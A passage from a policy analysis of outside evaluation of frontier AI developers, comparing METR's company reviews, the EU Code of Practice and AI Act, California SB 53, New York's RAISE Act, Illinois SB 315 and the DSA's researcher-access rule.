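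The OpenAI inquiry, with its short visit and fixed questions, fits AAL-1 at most. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2. It lasted longer, drew on a lot of private data and examined research across the company instead of a single model. But METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its staff, and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also decline requests, although Brinsa says the access exceeded METR's expectations.

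An evaluator in this position would struggle to detect a company that lied consistently. The same problem arose a year earlier in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out, but they had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith. Nothing suggests that it wasn't, but an audit at AAL-3 or above would not need that assumption.

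In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A company that cites METR's involvement as proof of outside oversight is therefore claiming more than METR did at the time.

### The European code

The EU comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of the most capable models. Its AI Act makes developers assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act but can show compliance by other means.

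The code's chapter on safety and security creates two separate duties. As part of its risk assessment, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators must have adequate access, information, time and resources.

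After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, if there is one
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that developers have trained to be helpful but not to refuse

The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The company can provide the access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for assessing applications, and it can be more selective about who gets access to the version without safeguards.

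The code also protects these evaluators in ways that American companies' voluntary promises often don't. A company must not take legal or technical action against them for their tests or for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Technical action would presumably include closing an evaluator's account.

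An independent academic can apply to be an evaluator, and may have a good case under the published criteria, but has no individual right to be accepted. The company reviews the applications and initially decides how many evaluators are "adequate", though the European Commission's AI Office can disagree. The duties concern systemic risks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a study of hiring bias would probably not qualify.

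The word "adequate" leaves a lot to argue about as well. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to give it some content. They separate access to the model from information about it and from the time available, and define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
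| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues believe the three levels correspond to different standards of access in the code, though these may change. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it creates more security problems and takes more of the company's staff time. They think technical measures and safeguards borrowed from other industries could probably manage these problems.

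METR's autumn assessment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. METR received information that few outsiders have ever been given, but it didn't test the unreleased models. That kind of access suits a question about how fast a company is progressing. Someone who wanted to know whether the models could help with a cyberattack would need to test them, but could do without the inside information. Experiments on audits have shown that which kind of access is useful depends heavily on the task.

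The Commission has stronger powers than the code gives to evaluators. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A university researcher could be one of those experts, but only at the Commission's invitation and for its purposes.

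### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a developer can report that there was no outside involvement.

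SB 53 also lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules apply to documents that the law requires the developer to publish, so they probably don't cover an evaluator's report like METR's. A similar rule for evaluators' reports would at least preserve the redacted evidence in case a court or regulator asked for it.

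SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees of the developer whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks. An embedded evaluator employed by METR would probably not be covered, despite doing similar work. The law also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which might eventually help academics who can't afford hardware for open-weight models but wouldn't give them access to closed ones.

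New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting could help outsiders learn sooner of an incident like the Hugging Face hack, but it wouldn't give them access to the logs.

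Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From then on, developers covered by the law won't be able to avoid outside scrutiny by not inviting evaluators. But the requirement doesn't give outsiders a right to conduct audits. Academics could take part only as members of the audit team, and the public would benefit mainly from whatever the auditors were allowed to disclose.

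In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet oblige any developer to admit an evaluator.

| Law or code | Outside evaluation | Right of access for independent academics |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with exceptions | None guaranteed; they can apply under published criteria |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission can order one | Only as experts the Commission appoints |
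| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose its extent | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit requirement | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not in force | None at present |

European law already handles access to social media data differently. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers who want private data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to accept them. A similar rule for AI models would let qualified academics examine a company even if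 it would not have chosen them.
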